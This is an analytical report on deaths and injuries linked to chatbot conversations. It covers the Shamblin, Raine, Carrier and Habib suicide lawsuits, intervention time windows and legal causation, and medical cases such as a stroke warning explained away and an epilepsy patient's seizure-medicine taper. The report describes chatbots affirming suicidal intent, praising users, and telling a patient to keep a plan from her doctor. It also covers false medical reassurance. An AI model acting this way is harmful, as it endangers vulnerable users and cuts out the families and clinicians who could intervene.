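| Kattimani and colleagues | Suicidal process as a whole | Median of 30 minutes |

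All these figures depend on memory. Deisenhammer and colleagues kept the delay before the interview short to limit forgetting, but they warn that someone who has just survived an attempt may want to play down or exaggerate the attempt. It's also hard to say exactly when a thought became a decision, and a patient in hospital may settle on "ten minutes" because it sounds about right.

The studies also leave out everyone who died. The Innsbruck patients who had taken longer to act reported a stronger intent to die, and the paper cites earlier suggestions that impulsive attempts are less lethal. Deaths may therefore follow longer deliberation than these figures suggest. The 2001 study is some evidence against this, since its participants had come close to dying and most of them still acted within an hour.

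ScienceAlert describes a later study in which most people who had attempted suicide had thought about it for either less than five minutes or more than three hours, a split that an average would hide. There may also have been earlier warning even when the final interval was short. Two thirds of the Innsbruck patients had attempted suicide before.

These intervals give anyone outside the conversation very little time to intervene. The review *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* argues that a clinician would have to discover the decision within the few minutes before the act, which is often impossible. OpenAI aims to review serious alarms in under an hour. If the alarm went off only at the moment of decision, a reviewer who took the full hour would be too late for about 71% of people like those in the 2001 study. An alarm set off by earlier talk of suicide would leave more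 time.

A chatbot that the person is already messaging can respond within those minutes. In Innsbruck, 63 of the 82 patients had contact with someone between the first thought and the attempt, usually by telephone with a partner, relative or friend, and rarely with a professional. Of those 63, 16 said that they wanted to die, and another 25 felt that they had at least hinted at it. A person who types the same hint to a chatbot at night may get only one or two more replies before acting, so it matters a great deal whether those replies persuade the person to wake someone up.

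### Why a delay can save a life

As far as anyone can tell, most people who survive a suicidal crisis don't die in the next one, so a delay may save lives. Deisenhammer and colleagues cite research in which 2% of people who attempted suicide died by suicide within a year, with the highest risk in the first six months.

A rough calculation extends this beyond the first year. The same paper cites estimates of 10 to 25 attempts for every death by suicide, and says that up to two thirds of those who die have attempted before. Suppose that people who attempt suicide do so three times on average, a little below the 3.4 of the Innsbruck patients. At ten attempts per death, there are 10 ÷ 3, or about 3.3, people who attempt for each person who dies. At most two thirds of one death comes from that group, so the share who eventually die by suicide is about

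(2/3) ÷ (10/3) = 20%

At 25 attempts per death, the share is 8%. The inputs are crude, and the number of attempts per person is a guess for people who weren't treated in a hospital. But if most survivors did go on to die by suicide, the inputs would have to be badly wrong.

People also stop partway through suicide attempts. In *Aborted Suicide Attempts*, a study of 135 psychiatric inpatients, over half reported having done so at least once. Their intent to die on those occasions was comparable to the intent behind actual attempts, so people who sincerely mean to die can still turn back.

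According to *Ambivalence model of suicidality [ABS-model]*, a paper on treating suicidal patients, nobody can predict whether or when someone will move into imminent danger, and a person can act while still undecided. The paper calls access to lethal means arguably the most important factor in that move, and restricting access one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide. A chatbot reply that gets someone to leave the place where they could act, or to let a friend in, might therefore help even if it doesn't change how they feel.

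### Zane Shamblin

Zane Shamblin's last conversation lasted far longer than the intervals in those studies, and he had first mentioned suicide more than seven weeks before it. Kuznia, Gordon and Lavandera of CNN (2025) reviewed the chat logs and reported much of the sequence.

He began using ChatGPT for homework in October 2023. The following January, when he mentioned discussing therapy with his father, the chatbot encouraged him to go ahead. By late 2024 his parents could see he was struggling and blamed a poor job market. He first hinted at suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT on 2 June 2025. It sent a long, sympathetic reply, with a suggestion to call 988 deep in the text.

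On 17 June his father asked the police to check on him, because his phone hadn't left the flat for days. Officers broke down the door and found him safe. He rang his parents in front of the officers and apologised. It was the last time he and his parents spoke. According to the lawsuit, ChatGPT told him "You don't owe them immediacy" when he asked it the next day how quickly he should answer their texts.

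In early July he raised suicide again, and a message appeared saying that a trained human was taking over, but no one did. When he asked whether ChatGPT could really hand the conversation to a human, it answered that it could not, and that the message came up automatically when a conversation got heavy.

The final conversation began just before midnight on 24 July. He said openly that he intended to die. The chatbot mostly affirmed him, though it occasionally suggested that he could change his mind. It did not give him a crisis-line number until near the end, when the message about a human taking over appeared again. He sent his last message at 4:11 a.m., and the chatbot's last reply praised him. CNN reports that the conversation lasted more than four and a half hours, but by the times it gives, it lasted a little over four. His parents read the logs two months later, at his roommate's suggestion.

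The parents knew their son was withdrawn and had done something about it, but they did not know he had been writing about suicide. He had been doing so for more than two weeks when the police broke down his door. If the officers had seen one relevant page of the logs, they might have responded differently after that.

The transcript establishes what the chatbot wrote and when the crisis line appeared, but not the effects the family alleges. Tech Justice Law's *Shamblin v. OpenAI*, a page by one of the organisations representing the parents, argues that the product isolated their son and pushed him to end his life, and that its deployment amounted to manslaughter. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the case, notes that the family also blames ChatGPT for his mental illness. The chatbot's replies favoured distance from his parents, but he had been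 pulling away from them for months, so the chatbot may have followed his withdrawal as well as deepened it.

In its reply, OpenAI pointed to an update in early October, about ten weeks after he died, that was meant to improve how ChatGPT handles distress.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine's case was the first to reach court, and it is the one OpenAI has answered in most detail. He began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it. He died on 11 April 2025, and his parents later found the conversations on his phone.

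According to his parents' complaint, he attempted suicide more than once in the weeks before his death and told ChatGPT about each attempt. The complaint alleges that the chatbot gave him information about methods and helped him plan. It also alleges that when he wrote that he wanted his family to notice a sign of what he intended and stop him, the chatbot urged him to keep it hidden. The complaint acknowledges that after another attempt, the chatbot advised him to seek medical care.

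According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint cites more than 200 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, a ratio of about six to one. The ratio is hard to interpret because a chatbot writes longer messages than a teenager does, and a reply that urges someone to call a suicide line also mentions suicide. Sorting ChatGPT's mentions into encouragement, discouragement and neutral information would make the count much more informative.

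The automatic flags described earlier are better evidence of what OpenAI's systems had detected, though they don't show that any employee saw them. The family argues that nobody intervened. After each attempt he survived, there were days or weeks in which someone could have stepped in.

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. The company cited ChatGPT's more than 100 referrals to help and the teen's suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it.

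Thubron reports more of the defence in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. According to OpenAI, Raine said that his suicidal thoughts began at age 11, that a change in medication made him worse, and that people he trusted ignored his repeated requests for help. OpenAI also argues that he broke its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice about self-harm, and that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the response disturbing and objected that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

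The logs that OpenAI relies on are under seal, so the public has only extracts chosen by the family and a description written by the company. Both could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times over seven months and also give replies that make the danger worse.

### Alice Carrier

Police told Kristie Carrier on 3 July 2025 that her daughter Alice had died by suicide the night before. Tech Justice Law's *Carrier v. OpenAI* (2026), the complaint she filed the following June, states that the family had no idea how badly Alice was suffering and that her mother learned of the conversations only in the months after the death.

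The complaint says Alice cried out for help to a chatbot, which assured her it would keep her company in her despair. If the chatbot wrote that, its reply was warm, and offering company is different from encouraging her to die. A crisis counsellor might say something similar, but would also ask about immediate danger and try to involve someone else. The case against the reply rests mainly on the absence of those steps.

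The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knowingly tuned the chatbot to keep Alice engaged at the expense of her safety, and it quotes an employee's admission that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew whether the launch was safe. If accurate, that remark is evidence of haste, but it does not show that anyone designed this kind of reply to keep a suicidal user engaged. The complaint is one side's account, without a reply from OpenAI, and it is weaker evidence than the Shamblin logs, which journalists have read.

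### Mathias Habib

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died on 22 April 2026, and his parents sued OpenAI in October. *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), by the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI, gives their account. He had used ChatGPT for nearly three years for help with homework, cameras and hiking routes. In January 2026 he decided to read the *Meditations* of the Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius and asked the chatbot whether Stoicism was a cult. His parents say that over the next three months it steered him towards Nietzsche, nihilism and existentialism.

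At about 2:10 a.m. on 30 March, while his mother was asleep in the same house, he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life. He died 23 days later. The family says that ChatGPT alerted no one, and that on the last night it helped him schedule a social media post. ChatGPT's parental controls could have notified his parents only if they had linked an account to his, and LBCI does not report whether they had.

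In the 23 days (about 550 hours) between the reply and the death, a reviewer working at a fraction of the speed OpenAI aims for with adults could have read that exchange and contacted someone. The gap also makes it harder to link the reply to the death, because a great deal can happen to a teenager in three weeks. The messages in between therefore matter at least as much as the one at 2:10.

LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته*, an Arabic report, carries the family's statement. Citing the logs, the parents say ChatGPT had recorded their son's age and described suicide in approving terms. They also object to its repeating Socrates' famous saying about the examined life. That objection carries much less weight, since any introductory philosophy course would include the saying. Expressing approval of suicide to a 15-year-old would be a serious failure in any context.

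Tech Justice Law (2026) states in its press release that ChatGPT led him into these conversations unprompted. His family says he brought up Stoicism himself, so the claim has to be that the chatbot changed the direction of the conversations. That is plausible for a product that suggests further questions, but a clever boy who enjoys Marcus Aurelius may also become interested in Nietzsche on his own. The full logs could settle who raised each subject. The Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria says the complete records are still needed to assess any connection between the conversations and the death.

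The family also says that Lebanese investigators found no history of mental illness or family conflict and named the philosophical conversations as a contributing factor. This would be rare support from outside the lawsuit, but the public account of it comes from the family. The lack of another explanation is also weak evidence that the conversations contributed, since people sometimes hide their distress from everyone around them. LBCI's report includes no response from OpenAI.

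### Whether the chatbot encouraged the act or failed to deter it

A family can hold the company responsible for one of these deaths only if the chatbot encouraged the act or failed to deter it, the person would otherwise have lived, and the company could have foreseen the harm.

A single reply can prove that a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, and Shamblin's logs contain several that would be hard to describe any other way. Proving that a chatbot failed to deter it requires a standard for what the chatbot should have done, and researchers have not agreed even on how often it should repeat a referral.

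OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is evidence against the claim that ChatGPT never tried to deter Raine. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him, because a chatbot can give both referrals and encouragement. Grok did both in the same message in the tests described earlier, and ChatGPT gave Shamblin a crisis-line number shortly before praising him.

The number of referrals also needs to be compared with the number of flagged messages. If 100 of the 377 flagged messages had each received one referral, 277 would have received none. Some of those 277 may not have needed one, and a good reply can help in ways other than naming a hotline. But the total alone doesn't show whether the referrals came at the moments of greatest danger, and in the Shamblin conversation a referral came far too late.

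### Whether the person would otherwise have lived

OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts belongs here. Let *p*₁ be the chance that a person in his situation dies, given the replies he actually received, and *p*₀ the chance given good replies. If bad replies never save anyone whom good ones would have lost, then the probability that the bad replies made the difference in a given death is

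(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If *p*₀ is 2% and *p*₁ is 5%, the replies made the difference in 60% of such deaths. The share is also 60% in a group with a tenth of the risk, where *p*₀ is 0.2% and *p*₁ is 0.5%. A long history of suicidal thoughts raises *p*₀, but if it raises *p*₁ in the same proportion, the share doesn't change.

The history helps OpenAI only if it means that the replies added less to the risk. If *p*₀ were 4% and *p*₁ still 5%, the share would fall to 20%. But the history could also mean that the replies added more, since someone already close to acting may be unusually sensitive to what he reads. "More likely than not", the usual standard of proof in American civil cases, corresponds to a *p*₁ more than twice *p*₀. Nobody has measured either number for any of these four people, and it's difficult to see how anyone could.

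How much harm can be attributed to a chatbot also depends on what would have happened without it. The Raine complaint compares ChatGPT with a trusted human who might have responded with concern and urged Adam Raine to get professional help, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI points to his statements that the people he approached had ignored him. If those statements are true, the complaint's comparison seems optimistic, because without ChatGPT he may have had nobody to talk to.

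A third comparison is with the same chatbot giving better replies. This seems the fairest way to judge the product, since OpenAI controls the replies and says it trains ChatGPT to give that kind of help. A chatbot could leave a lonely user better off than no reply would and still lead to his death by agreeing with him when he is most at risk. OpenAI's argument about the people who ignored Raine is weak under this comparison, and if anything suggests that he depended more on the chatbot's replies.

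Research on survivors is relevant to how long someone who died by suicide might otherwise have lived. Most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide, so a person who gets through one night will often never die that way. This is an average, though, and Raine had reportedly survived more than one attempt within a few weeks, which put him at much higher risk than most.

### Whether the company could have foreseen it

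Thubron reports that OpenAI pleads "unforeseeable use" among other defences in its answer to the Raine family's lawsuit. The family calls the death the predictable result of deliberate design choices. Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "unforeseeable", since a company may be able to foresee that some of its users will die after certain replies without being able to say which users.

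Research favours OpenAI on whether suicide can be predicted in individuals. *Suicide prediction, prevention, and the blame culture* reports that only a very small proportion of the people whom clinicians place at highest risk go on to die by suicide. A company that has only the messages is unlikely to do better than a psychiatrist who has met the patient.

The defence is weak when applied to users as a group. OpenAI had been training its models to respond to talk of self-harm since early 2023, which makes sense only if it expected such conversations. A rule against seeking advice about self-harm also suggests that someone at the company expected people to seek it. Former employees told Kuznia and colleagues that the company had long known the danger of sycophancy for distressed users, and one said it had been obvious that the company's course would harm individuals and children. They spoke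 anonymously, and because they spoke after the deaths, they may remember the danger as clearer than it seemed at the time.

Families who sue OpenAI must show that its precautions were unreasonable given what it knew at the time, but not that it could predict a particular death. When Raine died in April 2025, no family had yet sued OpenAI over a suicide. Shamblin and Carrier died that July, before the company admitted in August that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. By the time Habib asked his question in March 2026, OpenAI had been facing several such lawsuits for months. His family therefore has the strongest argument of the four on foreseeability.

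### What a transcript can prove

A complete transcript shows what the user disclosed and how the chatbot replied, with the order and time of each message. It can show that a warning came after four hours, or that a user gave his age. It can also disprove a company's claim that the chatbot kept recommending help, or a family's claim that it never did.

A transcript can't show what the user did between messages. The Shamblins' lawyers don't know whether Zane ever called the phone numbers he received, though they think it very unlikely that he did on the last night. A transcript also can't confirm that what the user typed was true. OpenAI relies on Raine's statements that others had ignored him, but he was an unhappy teenager describing the people around him, and he may have been wrong about what they had noticed. The families have a similar problem whenever they treat a message as proof of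 the writer's state of mind.

Transcripts sometimes record hesitation. On his last night, Shamblin wrote that he regretted missing his brother's graduation, and the chatbot's reply played the regret down. He had given a reason to stay alive, and the chatbot missed the chance to build on it, as a friend would have. A better reply might not have saved him, because people remain ambivalent right up to the act. But his regret is evidence against the idea that he had made up his mind before the conversation began.

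Motive is even harder to establish. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the Shamblins, said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2025) that OpenAI "designed GPT-4o to emotionally entangle users". A transcript may show entanglement, but only internal documents or testimony could show that someone intended it.

An investigator with access to the original model could learn a little more by restarting a conversation many times from a chosen point. If 90 of 100 attempts produced a dangerous reply, the fault would lie in the model's ordinary behaviour, but if only one did, the user was unlucky to receive a rare reply. The test would reveal a lot about the chatbot, but it would not directly show how the user would have responded to a different reply, because he answered only the one he received.

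## Medical decisions taken on a chatbot's advice

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom or a medicine usually want to stay well. Their messages would not raise concerns about self-harm, and a wrong answer can injure someone who was not in crisis when the conversation began.

A 2024 survey of 2,406 American adults, cited in Etkin and Joralemon's *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (2026), found that 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users, or about 7% of everyone surveyed, had changed their medication because of its answers, though some of those changes were probably sensible.

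### Three errors and the people who might catch them

A chatbot can reassure someone who needs urgent care, recommend a harmful substance or dose, or encourage a patient to stop a treatment that works. The time other people have to step in depends on the error and the illness.

| Error | How soon the damage can become permanent | Who would normally catch it |
|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | Hours for a stroke or a blood clot in the lungs, months for a slow-growing cancer | A doctor who examines the patient, or a relative who sees that he looks ill |
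| Harmful substance or dose | Minutes to hours for an overdose, weeks or longer for a slow poison | A pharmacist or prescriber if the substance passes through their hands, otherwise whoever is in the room |
| Stopping a treatment | Days for some seizure medicines, years for some blood pressure tablets | The prescriber at the next appointment, or a relative who notices a change |

Stopping a treatment is probably the hardest of these medical decisions for anyone else to notice. A pharmacist can question a dangerous prescription, but has no reason to call a customer who has stopped taking a medicine and still has a month's supply at home.

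Doctors can catch a medical decision based on a chatbot's advice only if they hear about it. Etkin and Joralemon cite pooled research in which patients did not disclose their use of herbal and similar remedies about two-thirds of the time, often because nobody asked. In a survey of nearly 1,700 American physicians, 29% said no patient had ever told them about using AI, while 30% believed most of their patients used it.

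Patients have been bringing bad advice from websites to their doctors for decades. Etkin and Joralemon argue that chatbot advice is different because the chatbot tailors its answer to the user's own question, which makes the answer look like personal medical counsel. The patient can also question the reasoning, and people tend to resist correction of advice they have drawn out themselves. This argument seems right, especially for stopping a medicine. A web page's warning against stopping without a doctor's approval stays the same however many times the patient reads it, but a chatbot may drop the warning after a few objections.

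### A stroke warning explained away

A transient ischaemic attack (TIA) is a temporary interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain. The symptoms pass, but a full stroke may follow within days, so doctors treat a TIA as an emergency. *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man in Switzerland who had a TIA after a procedure for an irregular heartbeat.

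A man had an episode of double vision after a medical procedure and contacted the doctor who had performed it. The doctor called it a harmless after-effect and told him to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if it happened again. When it did, he asked ChatGPT instead. He already suspected a stroke and hoped for a milder explanation that would save him the trip.

A patient asked ChatGPT whether visual disturbance was possible after his procedure, and it said yes. The published extract of its reply mentions medication, blood pressure and irritated nerves as causes, but not stroke. ChatGPT advised him to tell his doctor, then added that in most cases the problem soon goes away by itself. He stayed at home for about 24 hours, then called an ambulance after a third episode.

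At the hospital, a neurologist found numbness and clumsiness in his left hand, which cleared up within an hour. Scans showed no stroke. He went home after two days with no lasting deficit, so this was a near miss rather than a completed harm. If he had explained away a full stroke the same way, 24 hours would have been far too long to wait for clot-dissolving drugs, which doctors usually give only within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms.

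The paper's title goes further than the evidence in blaming ChatGPT for the delay, though it's fair to call the chatbot's reply a partial cause. A doctor had already offered the same reassurance, and the patient was hoping to hear it again. But the doctor had also given him instructions for a second episode. When that episode came, he had a good reason to go to hospital, and the chatbot's reply helped him disregard it.

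Saenger and colleagues then asked ChatGPT whether the visual disturbance could be a stroke. This time it said yes and warned against delaying medical care. The patient had asked a narrower question that had a true and reassuring answer, and someone hoping for good news is likely to ask that kind of question. The comparison illustrates the effect of wording more than it tests it, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question.

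Lawyers for Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, say in Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* that GPT-4o gave him inaccurate medical advice for months, used his faith to win his trust, and coached him to stay away from hospital while he developed blood clots in both lungs and nearly died. According to NewsX, he also alleges that the chatbot misdiagnosed him and gave him a personalised recovery plan. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care, diagnosis or treatment.

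The suit is at an early stage. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI, its chief executive Sam Altman, and still unidentified employees and investors as defendants. Clots in the lungs can kill within hours, so if the lawyers' account is accurate, Winters came much closer to irreversible harm than the Swiss patient did.

### Poisoning and overdose

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the bromide poisoning mentioned earlier. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He said that after consulting ChatGPT he had replaced table salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and used for three months. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then became more paranoid and began to hallucinate.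 He recovered in hospital over about three weeks.

The case is decent evidence that the man consulted a chatbot, but his doctors never saw the conversation, so nobody knows what he asked or whether the reply carried a warning. When they put a similar question to an older version of ChatGPT, it mentioned bromide and said that context mattered, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Bromide can reasonably replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the man may have received an answer about chemistry and applied it to his diet.

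He made the purchase without a pharmacist or prescriber who could have intervened. He had physical warning signs for three months, and the damage turned out to be reversible.

Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025, according to Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, which says the chatbot had encouraged him towards increasingly dangerous behaviour for months. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that his parents sued on 12 May 2026. They allege that on the day he died, ChatGPT recommended a mixture of substances and suggested another he could add. OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

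In the United States, anyone who may have taken something dangerous can call Poison Help at 1-800-222-1222. Someone who is hard to wake or struggling to breathe needs an ambulance first.

His mother says she had often talked to him about internet safety. But a parent in the next room can't tell that a mixture of drugs is taking effect in someone who seems to be asleep, and a doctor or pharmacist is rarely involved. The only person left from the table's right-hand column is a companion who is awake and knows what he has taken.

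### Bowen Wan

Wan's is the best documented medical case because the New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between her and ChatGPT, according to Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* (2026). She had epilepsy from the age of 14. She went on disability leave from Amazon in 2021 after her seizure medicine stopped working, according to Hindustan Times, and rarely left her flat. By 2025 she was sending more than 1,500 messages a week.

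In May 2025 a woman asked ChatGPT whether she could take less of a new antidepressant than her doctor had prescribed, without telling the doctor. ChatGPT said she absolutely could, and used a term for the practice that several medical professionals told the New York Times they had never heard.

The following January she asked about lowering the dose of her seizure medicine, which she feared was slowing her speech before job interviews. ChatGPT called the idea reasonable and achievable, then drew up schedules that went further than she had asked. Hindustan Times reports that within hours it went from advising her to see a doctor to praising her for no longer relying on a prescription. This was sycophantic, because the chatbot found medical-sounding reasons why she could have the clear head she wanted.

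Her neurologist, Nicholas Poolos, told the New York Times that he would never have considered such a reduction for her, and that advising it would have been malpractice because the drug was clearly working. The lawsuit alleges that the chatbot also kept moving the end date earlier, and NewsX reports that it did so by five or six days over two days in early February. Stopping seizure medicine can bring on severe seizures, so anyone who wants to come off it should speak to the prescriber first.

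Four days after she began tapering her medication, Wan felt confused while typing. The next day she found herself in bed and did not know how she had got there. Confusion and lost time can be signs of seizures, and City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* notes that her symptoms resembled earlier ones. ChatGPT, which had helped her stop the treatment, falsely reassured her that her brain was adjusting.

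The New York Times counted at least 158 times that she expressed worry about the reduction, or several a day over a few weeks. ChatGPT sometimes told her to talk to a medical professional, but in many chats, including some about alarming symptoms, it did not. Her messages, like her late question about restarting the medicine, suggest that she was still undecided, and a firm answer to any of them might have changed what she did next.

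#### The appointment and the blood test

The complaint alleges that before Wan's appointment with her primary care doctor, ChatGPT told her not to mention the plan. At the appointment, the doctor ordered a blood test that could have measured how much of the medicine was in her body. Wan declined the test, and ChatGPT allegedly praised her for that, IBTimes UK reports.

If the account is accurate, this is the most damaging allegation in the suit. Wan saw her doctor, who ordered a test that might well have exposed the danger, so the ordinary protection against a patient's bad decision was in place and nearly worked. Months earlier, Wan herself had raised the idea of not telling a doctor, so the chatbot may have been encouraging a wish she already had, but a human adviser with any medical training would have argued against it.

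Her parents were in China, and by 2025 she was speaking to them less. Mint reports that the family had trouble recognising her in their conversations. They had noticed that something was wrong, much as Zane Shamblin's parents had, but did not know what she was discussing with the chatbot.

#### Her last message and the cause of death

She sent her last message at about 8:01 p.m. Pacific time on 11 February, according to IBTimes UK, which cites the complaint. Hindustan Times puts it just after 11 p.m. "local time", which is probably the same moment in Eastern time. She asked about pain in her head, and ChatGPT allegedly answered that it was not dangerous and was a sign of her brain rebuilding itself.

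She had taken her last dose around 10 February, according to City News Service, and died on about the 12th. Her father rang many times and got no answer. Friends then went into the flat while her parents watched on a video call.

The medical examiner's finding, sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, does not show how much stopping the medicine contributed. By the calculation used earlier for the suicides, stopping it would account for half of the deaths among patients in her situation if it doubled the risk, and four fifths if it raised the risk fivefold. A test after her death found the medicine at about a fifth of the lower end of its usual effective range, and she had described symptoms like her old seizures. Both suggest a large increase in risk. The increase cannot be measured for one patient, but the defence that she might have died anyway is weaker than the cause of death implies.

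#### OpenAI's answer and the family's legal argument

The parents sued on 27 October 2026, alleging negligence, defective design and the practice of medicine without a licence. No court has ruled on the claims. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri called the case heartbreaking and said that newer models recognise possible emergencies better, ask the user for missing details and explain the next step more clearly. He added that doctors help OpenAI test its models.

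In their complaint, the family's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have put the same hard limit on medication advice as on reproducing copyrighted text. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, users cannot override the copyright rule in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority.

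A chatbot can decline to write a day-by-day plan for coming off a seizure medicine without refusing all questions about medication. Refusing them all would send some people with good questions about missed doses and side effects to worse sources. A day-by-day withdrawal plan is easy to recognise, and very few users would be worse off without one.

### A model that knows the answer and a user who doesn't get it

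Large language models now do extremely well in medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues at the University of Oxford (2026) tested whether this helps ordinary people. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written medical scenarios, drawn from a set of ten, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each participant to use one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

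| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. On their own, the models could name a relevant condition nearly every time, but the success rate fell by about 60 percentage points when a person had to get the answer from them.

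Part of the loss occurred because participants often described only some of the symptoms, as patients sometimes do with doctors. The models also misread some messages and could give different answers to very similar descriptions. Even when a model named a relevant condition, it often listed others too, and the participant chose one of those or none.

An examination question removes most of these difficulties. Its writer has already selected the facts that matter, and the candidate knows that a correct answer exists. Nobody has to act on it afterwards. For a person at home, a rough model of a good decision is

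P(good decision) = P(user gives the key facts) × P(model is right, given those facts) × P(user picks out the right advice and follows it)

With invented values of 70%, 95% and 60%, the result is about 40%. A perfect model would raise the 95% to 100%, but this would raise the result only to 42%. The biggest gains would come from improving the other two factors, for instance with a model that asks about symptoms the user hasn't mentioned. The formula leaves out people who would have decided well without any advice.

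The models did worse in the right-hand column of the table, where on their own they chose the right course of action only 56.3% of the time. That choice determines whether someone goes to hospital or stays at home. The participants were only imagining an illness, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic and describe it worse. All three models date from 2024, so the results bear more directly on GPT-4o, the model in the Wan and Winters cases, than on what people use now.

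#### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a dedicated space for medical questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judged urgency in 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case was run in 16 versions that changed details about the patient and the situation, producing 960 responses.

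ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook ones such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. But it told some patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes, or with breathing that was about to fail, to see a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, it was also more likely to change its recommendation, usually to less urgent care, if the description mentioned a friend or relative who downplayed the symptoms.

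OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect how people normally use the product. This is a fair objection to the 52% figure, because the result depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose and a real user might answer follow-up questions. It is a weaker objection to the finding about friends and relatives. People do repeat what their families tell them, and the Swiss patient could truthfully have written that his own doctor thought the double vision was harmless.

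#### Tone, disclaimers and bad advice

Users may reject a chatbot's bad advice. For *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron asked 115 people, most of them in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, to judge 15 chatbot replies about five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. Five of the replies were inaccurate, and seven carried a disclaimer. Some sounded confident and others tentative.

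Participants often recognised bad advice, but their success depended on the subject. Only 11% accepted a reply that dismissed heartburn as never dangerous, while 36% accepted one that attributed a headache and disturbed vision to eye strain or dehydration, and another 23% were neutral about it. Age and self-rated health literacy had no significant association with trust, so it would be hard to predict who is likely to believe a bad answer.

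Tentative wording made almost no difference to how confident participants thought the replies sounded. On a scale from 1 to 7, accurate replies averaged 5.4 when written confidently and 5.3 when written tentatively, while inaccurate replies averaged 4.0 and 4.1, respectively. Adding "probably" to a wrong diagnosis does not seem to make many readers more cautious, though Denecke and Gabarron did not check beforehand that the two styles sounded different.

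The results for disclaimers are harder to interpret. After the bad heartburn reply, 88.7% said they would seek a second opinion, compared with 50.4% after a sound reply about a rash. Both replies had disclaimers, and the quality of the advice alone could explain the gap. The researchers did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently or shuffle the order of the replies, and no clinician checked which advice was accurate. The study is a useful warning against relying on disclaimers, but it can't show how much they help.

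Etkin and Joralemon also cite an experiment in which lay people could not reliably tell inaccurate AI answers from physicians' answers and trusted both about equally.

Etkin and Joralemon cite two studies of chatbot answers about medicines. In one, nearly three quarters of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions were incomplete or wrong, and it invented references when asked for them. In the other, evaluators reviewed a set of answers already identified as risky, all about common drugs, and judged that more than a fifth could cause severe harm or death if followed. That share doesn't apply to chatbot answers about drugs in general. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

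### People who have no doctor to ask

Etkin and Joralemon are mainly concerned with who pays when the advice is wrong, but they don't fault patients for seeking it. Someone who has no physician, can't afford a specialist or has a question between appointments may learn something from a chatbot that they wouldn't have learned otherwise. OpenAI makes a similar case and adds that AI can help people deal with insurers and prepare for appointments.

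Much of the advice is good. Without a human user, models named a relevant condition in nearly 95% of the Oxford scenarios, and ChatGPT Health recognised the classic emergencies. Even a 2023-era ChatGPT urged prompt care when Saenger and colleagues asked it directly about a stroke. Their patient found the chatbot's explanation clear and his doctor's partly incomprehensible. Had the chatbot's explanation also been complete, he would have reached hospital a day sooner.

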